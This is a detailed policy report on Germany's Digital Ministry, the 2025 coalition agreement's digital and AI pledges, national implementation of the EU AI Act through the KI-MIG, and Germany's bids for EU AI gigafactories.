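# Germany's Digital Ministry (BMDS) and the digital and AI commitments of the 2025 coalition agreement

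## The coalition agreement and the new ministry

The Federal Ministry for Digital and State Modernization (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung, BMDS) is the newest ministry in Germany's federal government. Chancellor Friedrich Merz founded it on 6 May 2025, the day he took office, and Karsten Wildberger has led it since. Its remit covers fibre and mobile networks, the federal administration's IT, data law, the EU's rules on artificial intelligence and the reduction of bureaucracy. Earlier governments spread these tasks over half a dozen departments.

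Much of the ministry's work goes back to "Verantwortung für Deutschland" ("Responsibility for Germany"), the April 2025 coalition agreement between the Christian Democrats (CDU), their Bavarian sister party (CSU) and the Social Democrats (SPD).

### A contract without a court

German elections rarely give one party a majority, so parties that want to govern together first negotiate a coalition agreement, a programme for the coming four years. The leaders of the CDU, CSU and SPD signed the 2025 agreement on 5 May, after the SPD's members had voted on it and party bodies of the CDU and CSU had approved it.

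Germans call a coalition agreement a *Koalitionsvertrag*, and although *Vertrag* means contract, nobody can enforce it in court. The parties sign it, not the state. Under the constitution, members of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, are free to vote as they see fit, so the agreement cannot bind them. A firm that would gain from a pledge has no claim until parliament passes a law or a ministry spends the money. The parties enforce the agreement politically. A partner that breaks its word can expect the others to block something it wants or, in the worst case, to leave the coalition.

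A pledge can also lapse without any party breaking its word, because the budget chapter puts every measure in the agreement under a funding caveat (*Finanzierungsvorbehalt*). Each measure depends on the money being available. This was a large loophole for the digital pledges, because the negotiators did not know what they would cost. The working group's draft of 22 March 2025, Koalitionsarbeitsgruppe 3 - Digitales (2025), gives the additional costs as "XYZ" million euros. A table below this placeholder lists items such as a digital identity wallet and a sovereign cloud, but its columns for 2025 to 2028 are empty. The negotiators had sent the table to the finance ministry at about 11:30 the night before and were still waiting for an answer.

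Most of the digital pledges in the coalition agreement, *Verantwortung für Deutschland*, are in the passages on state modernization (pages 56 to 66), digital policy (pages 66 to 71) and research (pages 77 to 80). The best-known one is on page 4, in the chapter on the economy. CDU, CSU and SPD promised to establish Germany as an "AI nation", which they said meant massive investment in cloud and AI infrastructure and in combining AI with robotics.

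### Building the ministry

A German chancellor can create a ministry without a vote in parliament. Merz created the BMDS with a four-page decree, *Organisationserlass des Bundeskanzlers* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025), which also moved dozens of other tasks between departments. A year later, the opposition Greens asked how many posts had moved with the tasks, and the government gave the numbers in its written reply, *Ein Jahr Bundesministerium für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (Bundesregierung, 2026).

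| Previous home | Main tasks that moved to the BMDS | Posts moved by May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interior ministry | Digital administration, steering of federal IT, government networks, cybersecurity of the federal administration | 289.5 (14 more to follow) |
| Transport ministry | Digital and data policy, digital infrastructure | 128.6 |
| Economics ministry | Digital economy, law on data use, better regulation | 48 |
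| Finance ministry | The federal IT centre ITZBund (without its tax work), sovereign cloud | 41 |
| Justice ministry | Lead on the EU AI Act, office for reducing bureaucracy | 29 |
| Chancellery | Basic questions of digital policy, strategic foresight | 9.6 |

The transfers total about 546 posts, more than half of them from the interior ministry. Wildberger (2026), in *Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung*, told the Bundestag that seven people in an empty office had become 550 staff "from six ministries", though strictly they came from five ministries and the Chancellery. The ministry also received 175 new posts in 2025 and plans for about 700 posts in total.

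The BMDS (2026) organization chart of 1 May 2026 shows six departments:

- internal services
- communication and strategy
- state modernization and the reduction of bureaucracy
- digital infrastructure
- digital policy and the economy
- the Deutschland-Stack, a planned shared technical platform for federal, state and local government

At the end of April 2026, 109 of the ministry's posts were vacant. Internal services, the department that handles recruitment, procurement and the ministry's own budget, had the most vacancies, a third of the total, while the Deutschland-Stack department had only six. The ministry also relied on other ministries' IT until the end of March 2026.

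The ministry's budget took longer to settle than its personnel. On 1 October 2025 the Federal Court of Audit (Bundesrechnungshof), the independent auditor of federal spending, reported in its *Information über den beabsichtigten Einzelplan 24* (2025) that the draft 2026 budget included €5.7 billion for the ministry's tasks. Of this, €3.1 billion, mostly for broadband, was to come from the special fund for infrastructure and climate neutrality, a temporary fund financed by government debt. The other €2.6 billion was still in the budgets of the departments that were giving up tasks. They should have settled the handover by 1 August 2025 but had not. The auditors could not tell how much of the €1.6 billion for the ITZBund would move to the new ministry, since the finance ministry was to keep the tax systems.

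*Der Digitalhaushalt 2026* (Bertschek, Breithaupt and colleagues, 2026), a study by the economic research institute ZEW and the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, gives a newer, lower figure of about €4.5 billion for the money that the BMDS manages in 2026. More than two thirds of it comes from the special fund. If the fund's share stayed near €3.1 billion, the drop must be in the ministry's regular budget, and the tax systems are the most likely reason. More seriously, the study points out that the fund will expire and that nobody has said how the government will pay for these tasks afterwards.

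The Court of Audit also made specific complaints, many about projects that the BMDS inherited. The interior ministry had spent more than €90 million on a smartphone version of the electronic identity card. It judged in 2021 that the project would very probably fail, but continued it until the end of 2023. It also could not produce a reliable cost estimate for a cloud service behind the new EU digital identity wallet (EUDI wallet), a phone app for proving identity and storing official documents. The auditors noted that the interior ministry had often delivered shared IT too late. They urged the BMDS to ask federal agencies early what they need from the Deutschland-Stack, for which the draft budget allocated €256 million. The draft also appears to under-budget for FITKO, the joint IT body of the federal government and the states, setting aside €9.8 million although the federal share came to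 €56.6 million.

The BMDS promised to examine the value for money of its projects in future. It also promised to show, by the 2027 budget at the latest, how many of its new posts it needs.

### A veto, and where it stops

The BMDS can approve or block other ministries' IT spending under its IT approval power (*Zustimmungsvorbehalt*). According to the federal government, this power applies to spending of at least €500,000 a year or €3 million over a project's lifetime. It also covers smaller projects that serve strategic purposes, and IT projects from the coalition agreement count as strategic.

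By the end of March 2026 the ministry had reviewed more than 200 projects. It attached comments or conditions to more than 50 and rejected a few. Then the ministries began to prepare their 2027 budgets, and in April the number awaiting review rose tenfold. The BMDS had received 13 posts for this work in 2025, so it is hard to see how it could examine each project closely. The government calls the power an effective veto and plans to evaluate it in 2028.

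Merz exempted the defence ministry, police and security work, the foreign intelligence service and the tax administration from the veto. Bertschek and colleagues found that the armed forces are now the biggest category of digital spending in the core federal budget, so the veto does not cover the largest block of that money. It also does not cover self-governing public bodies, such as the statutory pension insurance, or the states and municipalities, which run most of the offices that citizens deal with.

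Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, also limits Wildberger's authority. Under Article 65, the chancellor sets the general guidelines of policy, and within them each minister runs his or her department independently, a principle known as the *Ressortprinzip*. Wildberger can stop another minister from buying software, but he cannot order that minister to start a project, draft a law or work faster. If two ministers disagree, the cabinet decides.

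Ministers outside the BMDS are responsible for most of the digital pledges. The research ministry took over responsibility for AI gigafactories, which are EU-backed data centres with around 100,000 advanced AI chips each, and for SPRIND, the federal agency for breakthrough innovation. Much of the "AI nation" pledge therefore depends on the research ministry, although the BMDS has its own units for AI and computing infrastructure. The economics ministry kept start-up policy, industrial policy and the energy questions on which data centres depend. The justice ministry gave up responsibility for the AI Act but gained consumer protection, including in online trade.

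The interior ministry kept responsibility for passports, identity cards and identity management, while the BMDS is developing the planned digital identity wallet. The interior ministry also oversees the Federal Office for Information Security, which the coalition wants to turn into a central authority for cybersecurity. The federal government told the Greens that this would require a constitutional amendment. The office's president also appears in the BMDS organisation chart as the federal government's chief information security officer.

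On page 61 of the coalition agreement, the parties promised to move the National Regulatory Control Council (*Nationaler Normenkontrollrat*) to the Chancellery. The council is an independent body that checks ministries' estimates of what a new law will cost citizens, firms and authorities. One day after the leaders signed the agreement, Merz instead moved responsibility for the council from the justice ministry to the BMDS. It was still there in May 2026, when the ministry's organisation chart included its chair and secretariat. There is a case for this arrangement, since the BMDS also leads on cutting bureaucracy, but it means the council has to check the bills of the ministry in which it sits.

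### Promises that can be counted

The promise about the council is easy to judge because the parties specified a place. On page 4 they also promised a digital one-stop shop through which founders can set up a company within 24 hours, which can be tested. Many other promises are vaguer, such as the "AI nation" in the pledges that immediately follow, for which the parties gave no figure or date.

Governments like open-source software, whose code anyone may read, use and change, because it makes them less dependent on single suppliers. In the March negotiating draft, Koalitionsarbeitsgruppe 3 - Digitales left two possible endings in brackets for the sentence on the federal IT budget: to define ambitious targets, or to reach an open-source share of 50% by 2029. The final text contains only "ambitious goals".

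With the 50% version, an auditor could have checked in 2029 whether the government had kept its pledge, although there would have been some disagreement about what to count. In April 2026 the Greens asked which targets the government had set in the meantime, and it had set none. The government answered that it was still working out its aims for open source, that these depended partly on a forthcoming EU strategy, and that it would discuss how to measure progress once that strategy was ready.

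In September 2025 Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry, identified 212 digital projects in the coalition agreement and rated each as complete, under way or not begun (Bitkom, 2025). Bitkom's *Bundesregierung hat jedes zweite Digitalvorhaben auf den Weg gebracht* (2026) raised the total to 217 by adding five projects from the government's later modernization agenda, and its *Ein Jahr Digitalministerium* (2026) raised it to 221 in April. The July figures come from Bitkom's *Bundesregierung hat zwei Drittel ihrer Digitalvorhaben auf den Weg gebracht* (2026). The October figures come from Bitkom's *Digitalpolitik* (2026), except for the share not begun, which comes from Retail-News' *Bitkom sieht bei Digitalpolitik zu wenig Umsetzungstempo* (2026).

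| Date | Projects | Complete | Under way | Not begun | Complete at the BMDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 212 | 3% | 39% | 58% | – |
| January 2026 | 217 | 6% | 45% | 49% | 7 of 62 |
| April 2026 | 221 | 9% | 53% | 38% | 9 of 65 |
| July 2026 | 221 | 12% | 57% | 31% | – |
| October 2026 | 221 | 14% | 59% | 27% | – |

The BMDS leads 65 projects, more than any other ministry, followed by economics with 30, interior with 27 and justice with 22. By April it had completed 14% of its projects and begun another 35. All the other ministries together had completed 10 of 156, or about 6%, roughly half the BMDS's rate. Bitkom's July release included no separate figure for the BMDS, so the April figures are the best guide to its record.

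The overall pace is slow. Between April and October 2026, the number of completed projects rose from 19 to about 31, or about two a month. At that rate, the government would finish around 90 of 221 by early 2029, when the next regular election is due. Bitkom made a similar projection in April and arrived at 95. Assuming a constant pace may underestimate the final total, since laws take time to draft and governments tend to finish many projects late in a term.

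Bitkom's headline percentages count every project equally, although Bitkom also rates each project's importance. A portal for reporting bureaucracy therefore counts as much as the Deutschland-Stack. "Complete" can mean only that the government has published a plan. In January Bitkom listed the modernization agendas, which are lists of intended reforms, among the completed projects, but in April it listed them among those merely begun. It may have meant their adoption the first time and their implementation the second, but readers cannot tell from the percentages. "Under way" is an even looser category, and Bitkom's April examples include a strategy for data centres.

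Bitkom, which decides what counts as a digital project and when one is finished, is also an interested party. The Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), its entry in the Bundestag's register of lobbyists, lists it as a business association with membership fees as its first source of income. When it launched the monitor, it also called for cheaper electricity for data centres. None of this makes the count wrong, and Bitkom has published poor results for the government as well as good ones.

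### The Greens' question and the government's reply

The Greens had wanted a digital ministry and still do. In April 2026 they complained that the BMDS had not become the department that steers digital policy across the government (Lenhard, Dillschneider and colleagues, 2026, *Ein Jahr Bundesministerium für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung*). They wrote that its first year had stood out mainly for delays. The move into its Berlin headquarters was unfinished, its own IT was a few weeks old, and agreements with the other ministries had taken many months. They also saw unclear responsibilities as one reason Germany's voice in European digital policy was weaker than it should be.

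The government's own figures largely support the Greens' criticism of the delays. In its reply of 6 May 2026, the government confirmed the late IT and the vacancies, but described the difficulties as normal for a new ministry and said that staff had overcome them. The charge about steering is harder to settle. The BMDS has reviewed two hundred projects and issued a few refusals, which shows that it uses its veto, but a veto is less than the leading role the Greens had in mind. Wildberger conceded in the Bundestag on 7 May that responsibilities were scattered and change was difficult, but said that things were moving again.

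The Greens also asked what concrete targets the ministry has for 2026 and how it measures them. In its reply, the federal government pointed to eight "breakthrough projects" on the ministry's website, the coalition agreement and the modernization agendas. It added that the ministry tracks the progress of individual projects internally with performance indicators, but gave no results.

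## Applying the EU AI Act with little bureaucracy

The EU's AI Act bans a few uses of artificial intelligence, such as social scoring, and sets strict duties for high-risk systems, those used in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit scoring or medical devices. As an EU regulation, it applies directly in Germany, so the German government cannot reduce these duties on its own. The government can decide which authorities supervise firms and what help firms get. To go further, it has to persuade the other EU countries to change the Act.

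CDU, CSU und SPD promised to work on both fronts. On page 70 of the coalition agreement they undertook to:

- push for lighter burdens on business as the EU fills in the Act's technical and legal details, and adapt EU digital law
- apply the Act in Germany in an innovation-friendly way and with little bureaucracy
- keep market surveillance, the checking of products for compliance, from becoming fragmented
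- give firms a central service desk
- involve civil society and trade unions appropriately
- support "AI Safety" in the development of key technologies
- examine whether EU liability rules need to change because of AI

On page 6 they also promised innovation-friendly regulation for industrial AI, the kind that runs in factories and machines.

### Almost a year late

Every EU country had to name its supervisory authorities by 2 August 2025. Germany named its authorities in the KI-MIG, the law on market surveillance and innovation promotion for AI, which entered into force on 29 July 2026.

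The repost site longform.social attributes the missed deadline to the early federal election of February 2025. The election explains part of the delay. The previous government's economics and justice ministries had written a draft, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (Bundesministerium für Wirtschaft und Klimaschutz und Bundesministerium der Justiz), but it never became law. The BMDS, founded three months before the deadline, produced its own draft under the same title in September 2025 (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung, 2025). The new draft replaced "ensuring conformity" in the short title with "promoting innovation".

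The cabinet then took another five months. It adopted the bill on 11 February 2026, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz's *Federal Government draft bill to implement EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. The election cannot explain this delay, as the Greens, who had called for action in October 2025, said in committee.

Parliament moved faster, with the Bundestag passing the law on 11 June 2026 and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, consenting on 10 July (Simmons & Simmons, *The German AI Act Implementing Law*, 2026). *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland* (Pappelbaum, 2026) reports that a bid to send the law to the two chambers' mediation committee failed.

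The delay did limited damage because the duties for high-risk systems, which are far more numerous than the bans, had not yet begun to apply. But the bans had applied since February 2025, and for almost a year Germany had no designated authority to enforce them.

### Which authority a firm faces

The Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which regulates telecoms, energy, post and rail, is now Germany's main AI supervisor. The implementing law, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), makes it responsible for every AI system not assigned to another body. The exceptions are large and depend on who uses a system and for what.

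| Case | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| A firm sells hiring software | Federal Network Agency |
| A bank uses that software to choose staff | Federal Network Agency |
| A bank uses AI to check a customer's creditworthiness | BaFin, the federal financial regulator |
| A manufacturer builds AI into a medical device | The authority that already checks its devices |
| A city administration uses the hiring software | An authority chosen by the state |
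| A newspaper uses AI for its journalism | An authority chosen by the state |
| The federal police use high-risk AI to investigate crimes | An independent chamber at the Federal Network Agency |

BaFin is responsible only for AI "in direct connection" with a regulated financial activity, so a bank can face two AI supervisors. The Bundesrat wanted to delete the word "direct", since a bank would otherwise have to determine whether BaFin is responsible for each system. In its reply, the Bundesregierung (2026) cited hiring and credit scoring as clear cases and argued that nearly all others would be just as clear. It did not want BaFin to build up expertise in personnel matters.

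The Bundesrat had asked about a harder case, AI for a bank's risk management, which is neither a service to customers nor an ordinary office task. It pointed out that the AI Act's recitals mention risk management as a reason for involving financial regulators. The government expected to settle borderline cases quickly, but the KI-MIG has no binding procedure for doing so. Simmons & Simmons contrast this with EU data protection law, under which a European board can decide disputes between authorities.

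For medical devices, toys and other regulated products, the government followed the principle of one authority per product. It argues that nobody can judge the risk of an AI system separately from the device it controls. Manufacturers also keep dealing with the authority they already know, which is simpler for them, but many authorities have to learn the AI Act.

### The states' objections

The Bundesrat objected to this trade-off in its opinion of 27 March 2026. It warned of duplicate structures and a shortage of specialists, and asked for the Federal Network Agency to supervise AI in regulated products as well, but the government refused.

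The states were even less happy about supervising their own and their municipalities' public bodies, which include most police forces, schools and courts. Each state must now designate its own AI supervisor for these bodies. The Bundesrat gave the example of tax software, which one state develops and all 16 use. Up to 16 authorities could examine the same program and reach different conclusions.

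As remedies, the states proposed letting the authority in the developing state decide for all of them, or letting states hand their supervision to the Federal Network Agency by treaty. The government said in April that it was examining both, but neither is in the final law. It also rejected a twelve-month transition period, during which the federal agency would have had to supervise state authorities, because it had serious constitutional doubts about such supervision.

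The KI-MIG creates a coordination and competence centre at the Federal Network Agency. It provides expertise to other authorities on request, offers training and works towards uniform answers to legal questions. In June the Bundestag added the option of a joint federal and state committee on AI. But the centre can only advise state authorities. The government believes a stronger role would violate the constitutional ban on mixed administration, in which federal and state authorities decide jointly.

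The association of the TÜV testing companies, whose business includes product certification, welcomed the consolidation of supervision and urged the authorities to build up quickly, according to a press release in Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-MIG* (2026). But DIHK (2026), the umbrella organisation of the chambers of commerce, called the market surveillance rules partly opaque.

The coalition's promise of unfragmented supervision holds well enough for the maker of a single product, who will usually deal with one AI supervisor. It does not hold for the public sector, where the government conceded that differing assessments could create legal uncertainty. A company that sells the same software to private firms and to city halls in several states will also encounter divided supervision.

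### A chamber for sensitive uses

The AI Act requires countries to entrust the supervision of high-risk AI in law enforcement, migration, the courts and elections to a data protection authority or to a body that meets the same standards of independence. Germany's data protection authorities argued in 2024 that they should supervise compliance with the Act themselves. The government instead set up an independent AI market surveillance chamber within the Federal Network Agency.

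The chamber's three members are the agency's president and vice-presidents. They decide by majority and may not take instructions. Agency staff answer only to these members when working for the chamber. The chamber must report to the Bundestag every year, for the first time by 31 March 2027. It does not cover state authorities, so most German police forces and courts are outside its remit. It also does not review whether an individual use of remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, was lawful.

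The Bundesrat doubted that this arrangement complied with EU law and warned of infringement proceedings. It asked the government to consider involving the data protection authorities. The government replied that it had examined the question thoroughly and that a fully independent chamber met the standard. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), the digital committee's report, records that the opposition Left party objected to having the same people run the chamber and the agency. The Greens, also in opposition, wanted a separate unit modelled on Germany's supervisor for online platforms.

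This criticism has some force because the BMDS supervises the agency's other AI work, so the same three people have to accept the ministry's direction in one role and refuse it in the other. Simmons & Simmons also see a problem in Germany's creation of a new authority, because the AI Act refers to one already "designated" under the EU's rules on data protection in policing. Other language versions of the Act are worded more openly, so a court may have to decide.

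The data protection authorities keep their existing powers, and AI supervisors must involve them when a case concerns data protection. The Greens also wanted the authorities to be able to issue binding guidelines to the AI supervisors, but the coalition and the AfD voted down the motion that included this demand.

### Help for firms

The service desk was the quickest promise to keep. Wildberger presented it on 3 July 2025, less than two months after taking office and more than a year before the KI-MIG entered into force. It is mainly for small and medium-sized firms and start-ups (Bundesnetzagentur, 2025). An online questionnaire helps firms find out whether the Act covers their system, whether transparency duties apply and whether the system could be high-risk or banned (heise online, *Federal Network Agency launches AI helpdesk to better advise companies on usage*).

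It is harder to tell how well the desk works. In June 2026 the Bundestag's digital committee called for indicators to measure the quality of the agency's advice. Public bodies can also ask the agency whether a particular system is high-risk, but only if the responsible ministry has first signed an agreement to cover the cost and the posts.

The KI-MIG also requires the agency to run at least one regulatory sandbox, a controlled environment in which firms develop and test AI with guidance from the authorities. The AI Act gives small firms priority, and the German law extends this to universities, their spin-offs and research institutions. The agency had practised in a pilot project with the federal data protection commissioner and the state of Hesse. The Hessisches Digitalministerium (2026) published the project's final report. When the law took effect, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) described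 setting up the sandbox as the core of its support for innovation.

The Bundesrat complained that the plans provided no technical infrastructure on which firms could train and test their systems. The government answered that its cost estimate already covered what the agency needed. The Bundesrat also warned that a firm could deal with one authority in the sandbox and another once its product was on the market.

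That problem has now come up in North Rhine-Westphalia's plans to become the first state with an AI sandbox. In *Gerangel im Sandkasten*, Botta (2026) criticises the state's draft for separating supervision in the sandbox from later market surveillance. The draft also splits up data protection supervision, and he sees no benefit in this. Botta, who testified at the Bundestag's hearing on the KI-MIG, considers the idea of a state sandbox sound but expects disputes over responsibility.

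Firms may also test high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox. They submit a plan, and if the authority does not answer within 30 days, the test counts as approved. The AI industry association KI Bundesverband (2026) praised this as a strong signal against delays. However, the rule comes almost word for word from the AI Act, so the German government deserves little credit for it.

The KI-MIG adds no substantive duties for firms beyond those in the AI Act, apart from procedures for registering with German authorities, and the government estimated its cost to business at zero. This is what "little bureaucracy" could mean in a national law. That estimate excludes the cost of complying with the AI Act itself, which is what firms complain about.

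### Complaints, fines and exemptions

Anyone can complain about a breach of the AI Act to the Federal Network Agency without knowing which authority is responsible. The agency forwards the complaint to that authority and tells the person where it went. The Greens wanted binding deadlines for handling complaints, but the law contains none.

Supervisors can inspect premises, demand documents and examine systems remotely through technical interfaces. The fines come in three tiers:

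- up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for banned practices
- up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for most other breaches, including breaches of the duties for high-risk systems
- up to €50,000 for a set of further offences in the KI-MIG, such as withholding documentation or failing to explain a decision to the person it affects

The EU set the first two tiers, and the German legislature set the third. Public bodies pay no fines. Simmons & Simmons doubt that this complies with the AI Act, which arguably lets countries set the level of such fines but not exempt public bodies entirely.

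Federal tax offices have a further safeguard. If the Federal Network Agency suspects that one of them is breaking the Act with AI used in tax administration, it can act only with the finance ministry's agreement. It may set the ministry a deadline, and if the two have not agreed by then, the case passes to the ministry, which then supervises its own tax administration.

### Posts and money

The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (Bundesregierung, 2026), estimates the cost to public administration at about €49 million a year. States and municipalities bear €33.1 million of this and the federal government €15.9 million. The Federal Network Agency needs 43 more posts, the Federal Office for Information Security 13, a technical service agency for the security authorities eight and the occupational safety institute five.

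The states distrusted these figures, especially the one-off cost of €28,000 for all states and municipalities together. They said they had been given too little time to answer the surveys behind the estimate, and that the duty to supervise their own public bodies had first appeared in the government's bill. The government answered that the states surveyed accounted for 76.5% of state market surveillance and that it had no concrete evidence of an error. It also refused to pay, because under the constitution each level of government finances its own tasks. The estimate may prove right for recurring costs, but €28,000 for setting up supervision in 16 states is hard to believe.

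The 43 posts were an estimate of need, and the government left the details to later budgets. Moraht (2026) reported in *Bundesnetzagentur (BNetzA): Aufsicht ohne Aufseher* in August 2026 that the government planned no further posts for the agency's services and platforms division, despite new duties under the AI Act and several other digital laws. The gap between planned posts and calculated need had become huge. If the gap persists, supervision will be light largely because of understaffing rather than good design.

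### What changed in Brussels

Only the EU could reduce the duties in the AI Act. In November 2025 Germany and France jointly called for a twelve-month delay to the rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission proposed a delay the same month in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws.

The package moves the start date of the rules for uses such as hiring and credit scoring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and sets a start date of 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The bans remain in force. The European Parliament approved the new deadlines on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Ad Hoc News. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, had already approved the changes in principle.

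For German industry, the most important change concerns machinery. Under the original Act, a manufacturer whose machine contained high-risk AI would have had to meet both the AI Act's requirements and the EU's machinery rules. The Omnibus moves machinery to a different list, so the AI requirements will come through the machinery rules alone. According to the Bundestag committee's report, the Commission must write these requirements by 2 August 2028. This gives manufacturers more time, but they do not yet know how strict the requirements will be.

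This comes close to what the coalition promised for industrial AI, but only for one branch of it. Medical devices remain directly under the AI Act. It is uncertain how much credit the German government deserves for the result, since other governments and much of European industry also wanted relief.

The delay also affects Germany's plan to review its new supervisory structure. The KI-MIG requires a first evaluation within 18 months, by late January 2028. By then the duties for hiring and credit scoring will have applied for less than two months, and those for medical devices will not yet apply. The second evaluation, due by July 2029, should have much more evidence to assess.

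### Civil society, AI safety and liability

The KI-MIG requires the coordination centre to involve civil society, trade unions, business, researchers and the states regularly and transparently. It does not specify a forum or give any of these groups a seat. The Bundestag's digital committee plans to discuss the law's application with outside experts twice a year. The Greens had proposed an independent advisory board with its own budget and secretariat, but the committee rejected their motion.

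The ten experts at the March 2026 hearing included the federal data protection commissioner and representatives of the consumer federation and AlgorithmWatch, which investigates the effects of automated decisions. None came from a trade union, although hiring and personnel management are among the Act's high-risk uses. The SPD pointed to the twice-yearly discussions and the earlier evaluation as improvements. The Greens replied that the coalition's amendments adopted too little of the experts' advice.

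The coalition agreement mentions AI safety in only half a sentence and does not define it. Researchers often use the term for work on preventing advanced AI systems from causing serious harm or escaping human control. The KI-MIG creates no institute for such work, and the cost summary in the government's bill has no budget line for it. The closest match is a useful but much narrower new task for the Federal Office for Information Security, which is to help set criteria for checking the cybersecurity of high-risk systems.

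The parties promised only to examine whether EU liability rules need to change. Two months before they presented their agreement, the European Commission had announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI liability directive. Fines under the KI-MIG go to the state, and the law gives people harmed by an AI system no new claim to compensation.

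## AI goals, computing power and networks

In their coalition agreement, CDU, CSU and SPD made measurable promises about chips, data centres and fibre lines, along with the broader goal of becoming an "AI nation", which is hard to say when a country has reached. Three ministries share most of the work of carrying them out.

| Pledge | Page | Main responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Establish Germany as an "AI nation", with "massive" investment in cloud and AI infrastructure | 4 | Shared, mainly research ministry and BMDS |
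| Bring at least one European AI gigafactory to Germany | 68 | Research ministry |
| Start a 100,000-GPU programme | 78 | Research ministry |
| Set up linked centres of top AI research | 78 | Research ministry |
| Build data centres faster, especially in eastern Germany | 68 | BMDS |
| Make it easier to connect data centres to the power grid | 68 | Economics ministry, with the BMDS |
| Lay fibre into every home, including rented flats | 68 | BMDS |
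| Pass a law that gives network building overriding public interest | 69 | BMDS |

GPUs are the chips on which companies train and run AI models. The gigafactory and the GPU programme are one project, since the parties wrote "AI-Gigafactory" in brackets after the number of GPUs. They set no date for the "AI nation" or the other pledges. They also didn't say who would make the "massive" investment, so on a generous reading private money could count towards it.

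### Seven places for the whole EU

The German government cannot keep its gigafactory promise alone, because a site has to win an EU competition. EuroHPC JU, a joint supercomputing initiative of the EU and participating countries, opened the competition for up to seven sites on 30 July 2026. According to its *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), groups of companies, public bodies and investors will build and run the sites, while the EU and national governments buy computing time. The state acts as an "anchor customer", whose purchases should persuade private investors to pay for the rest.

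EuroHPC JU expects the sites to be spread over at least seven countries. There will be at most seven sites, so Germany is very unlikely to win more than one unless it takes part in a cross-border project.

DW (2026) puts public funding from the EU and its member states at €10 billion and private funding at €20 billion. The sites come in two sizes. The chip minimums below are from *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) by the think tank Open Future, and the funding limits are from *Digitale Souveränität*, a dpa news agency report in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung.

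| | Medium sites | Large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number | up to 4 | up to 3 |
| Advanced AI chips per site | at least 75,000 | at least 100,000 |
| EU money per site, first phase | up to €100 million | up to €200 million |
| EU money per site, second phase | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |

If all seven sites receive the maximum, the EU pays €1 billion in the first phase and €4 billion in the second. Only the first €1 billion is firm, because the rest depends on the next long-term EU budget, which starts in 2028 and which the member states have yet to agree on. Member states are also expected to match the EU's contribution. A large site in Germany could receive about €2 billion of public money in total, but only about €400 million, half of it German, would come in the first phase.

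Germany is aiming for one of the three large AI data centres. *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* (Haeck, 2026) lists five countries backing the biggest hubs: Germany, Greece, Portugal, Italy and Spain. A medium site would still fulfil the promise on page 68 of the coalition agreement, but with the minimum of 75,000 chips, it would fall short of the 100,000 on page 78.

Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026. In October the organisers moved the deadline to 3 December because nobody had submitted a bid, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). On 5 November they extended it again for one of the two lots, to 4 February 2027, because governments needed time to finish their budget procedures and commit their share, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory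 Consortia* (2026). The December deadline stood for the other lot. If the lots follow the order of dpa's two funding classes, that lot was for large sites, the class Germany backs, and bidding for it is now over.

EuroHPC JU planned to choose the winners in early 2027 and expects them to start operating within 18 months. A German gigafactory could then open in the second half of 2028, shortly before the next regular election. Another delay of a few months would move the opening past the end of the term.

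### Many German bidders

In the summer of 2025, Deutsche Telekom, Ionos, SAP, Siemens and the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland, tried to put together a joint German proposal for an AI gigafactory. On the day the EU expected first expressions of interest, heise online's *Billion-euro project for AI gigafactory of German tech companies failed for now* reported that the companies could not agree. SAP and Siemens had been very reserved, according to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung.

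That November a co-head of Schwarz Digits, the Schwarz Group's digital arm, announced that his company had teamed up with Telekom to bring the gigafactory to Germany (heise online, *Deutsche Telekom and Schwarz Group*). But by July 2026 dpa was again describing the two as rivals. Ionos has partnered with the construction company Hochtief, and heise online's *EU funding* describes their plan for a data centre by 2027. Smaller firms such as Impossible Cloud from Hamburg and Blue Swan from Bavaria are also interested. Polarise (2026), a cloud provider from Düsseldorf, announced in August that it intended to bid as part of a consortium.

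These companies are probably competing for a single German place. The competition gives EuroHPC JU a choice, but it also splits the German customers and investors that a site of this size needs.

Telekom may not build at all. Bernhard reports in *Ausverkauft* that at a press conference in November 2026, chief executive Tim Höttges said he was disappointed by the EU's terms. He had expected public customers to use 30% to 35% of the site, but that share turned out to apply only to the computing part, so he now expects 10% to 15% at most. Operators must keep 60% of their capacity available for the public sector. On Höttges's figures, at least three quarters of that reserved capacity could stand idle, which he said his investors could not finance at present.

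Höttges was speaking as a potential bidder, so he had good reason to push for better terms. Still, his objection concerns a central part of the funding model. An anchor customer reduces investors' risk only if it buys a lot, and a large reservation without matching purchases increases it. Höttges added that Germany badly needs one or more gigafactories, and that Telekom wants to build one in Bavaria if it can make money from it.

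### 100,000 chips in megawatts and euros

A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, a type that Telekom uses in Munich, draws up to about 14 kilowatts, or 1.8 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 100,000 chips need about 180 megawatts, or a little over 200 with cooling. Telekom's Munich plant started with up to 10,000 chips and is doubling them, which will bring the site to 20 megawatts, or only roughly one kilowatt per chip. But 200 megawatts is the safer estimate, because Munich also uses a second class of cards and Telekom has not said exactly how many chips it is adding.

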